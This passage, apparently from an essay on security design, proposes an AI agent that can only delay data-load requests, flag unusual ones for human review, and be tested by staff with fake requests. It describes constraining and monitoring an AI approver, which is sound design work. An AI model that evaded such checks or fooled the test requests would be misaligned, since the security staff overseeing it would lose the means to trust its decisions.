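An agent could still serve as an extra check that could delay a request but not grant one. It could compare each of the 2,000 daily loads in the earlier example with the researcher's project and send the unusual ones to a person. If it flagged 1% and each took five minutes to check, review would take 100 minutes a day. Security staff would have to test the agent with fake requests, as they would a human approver.
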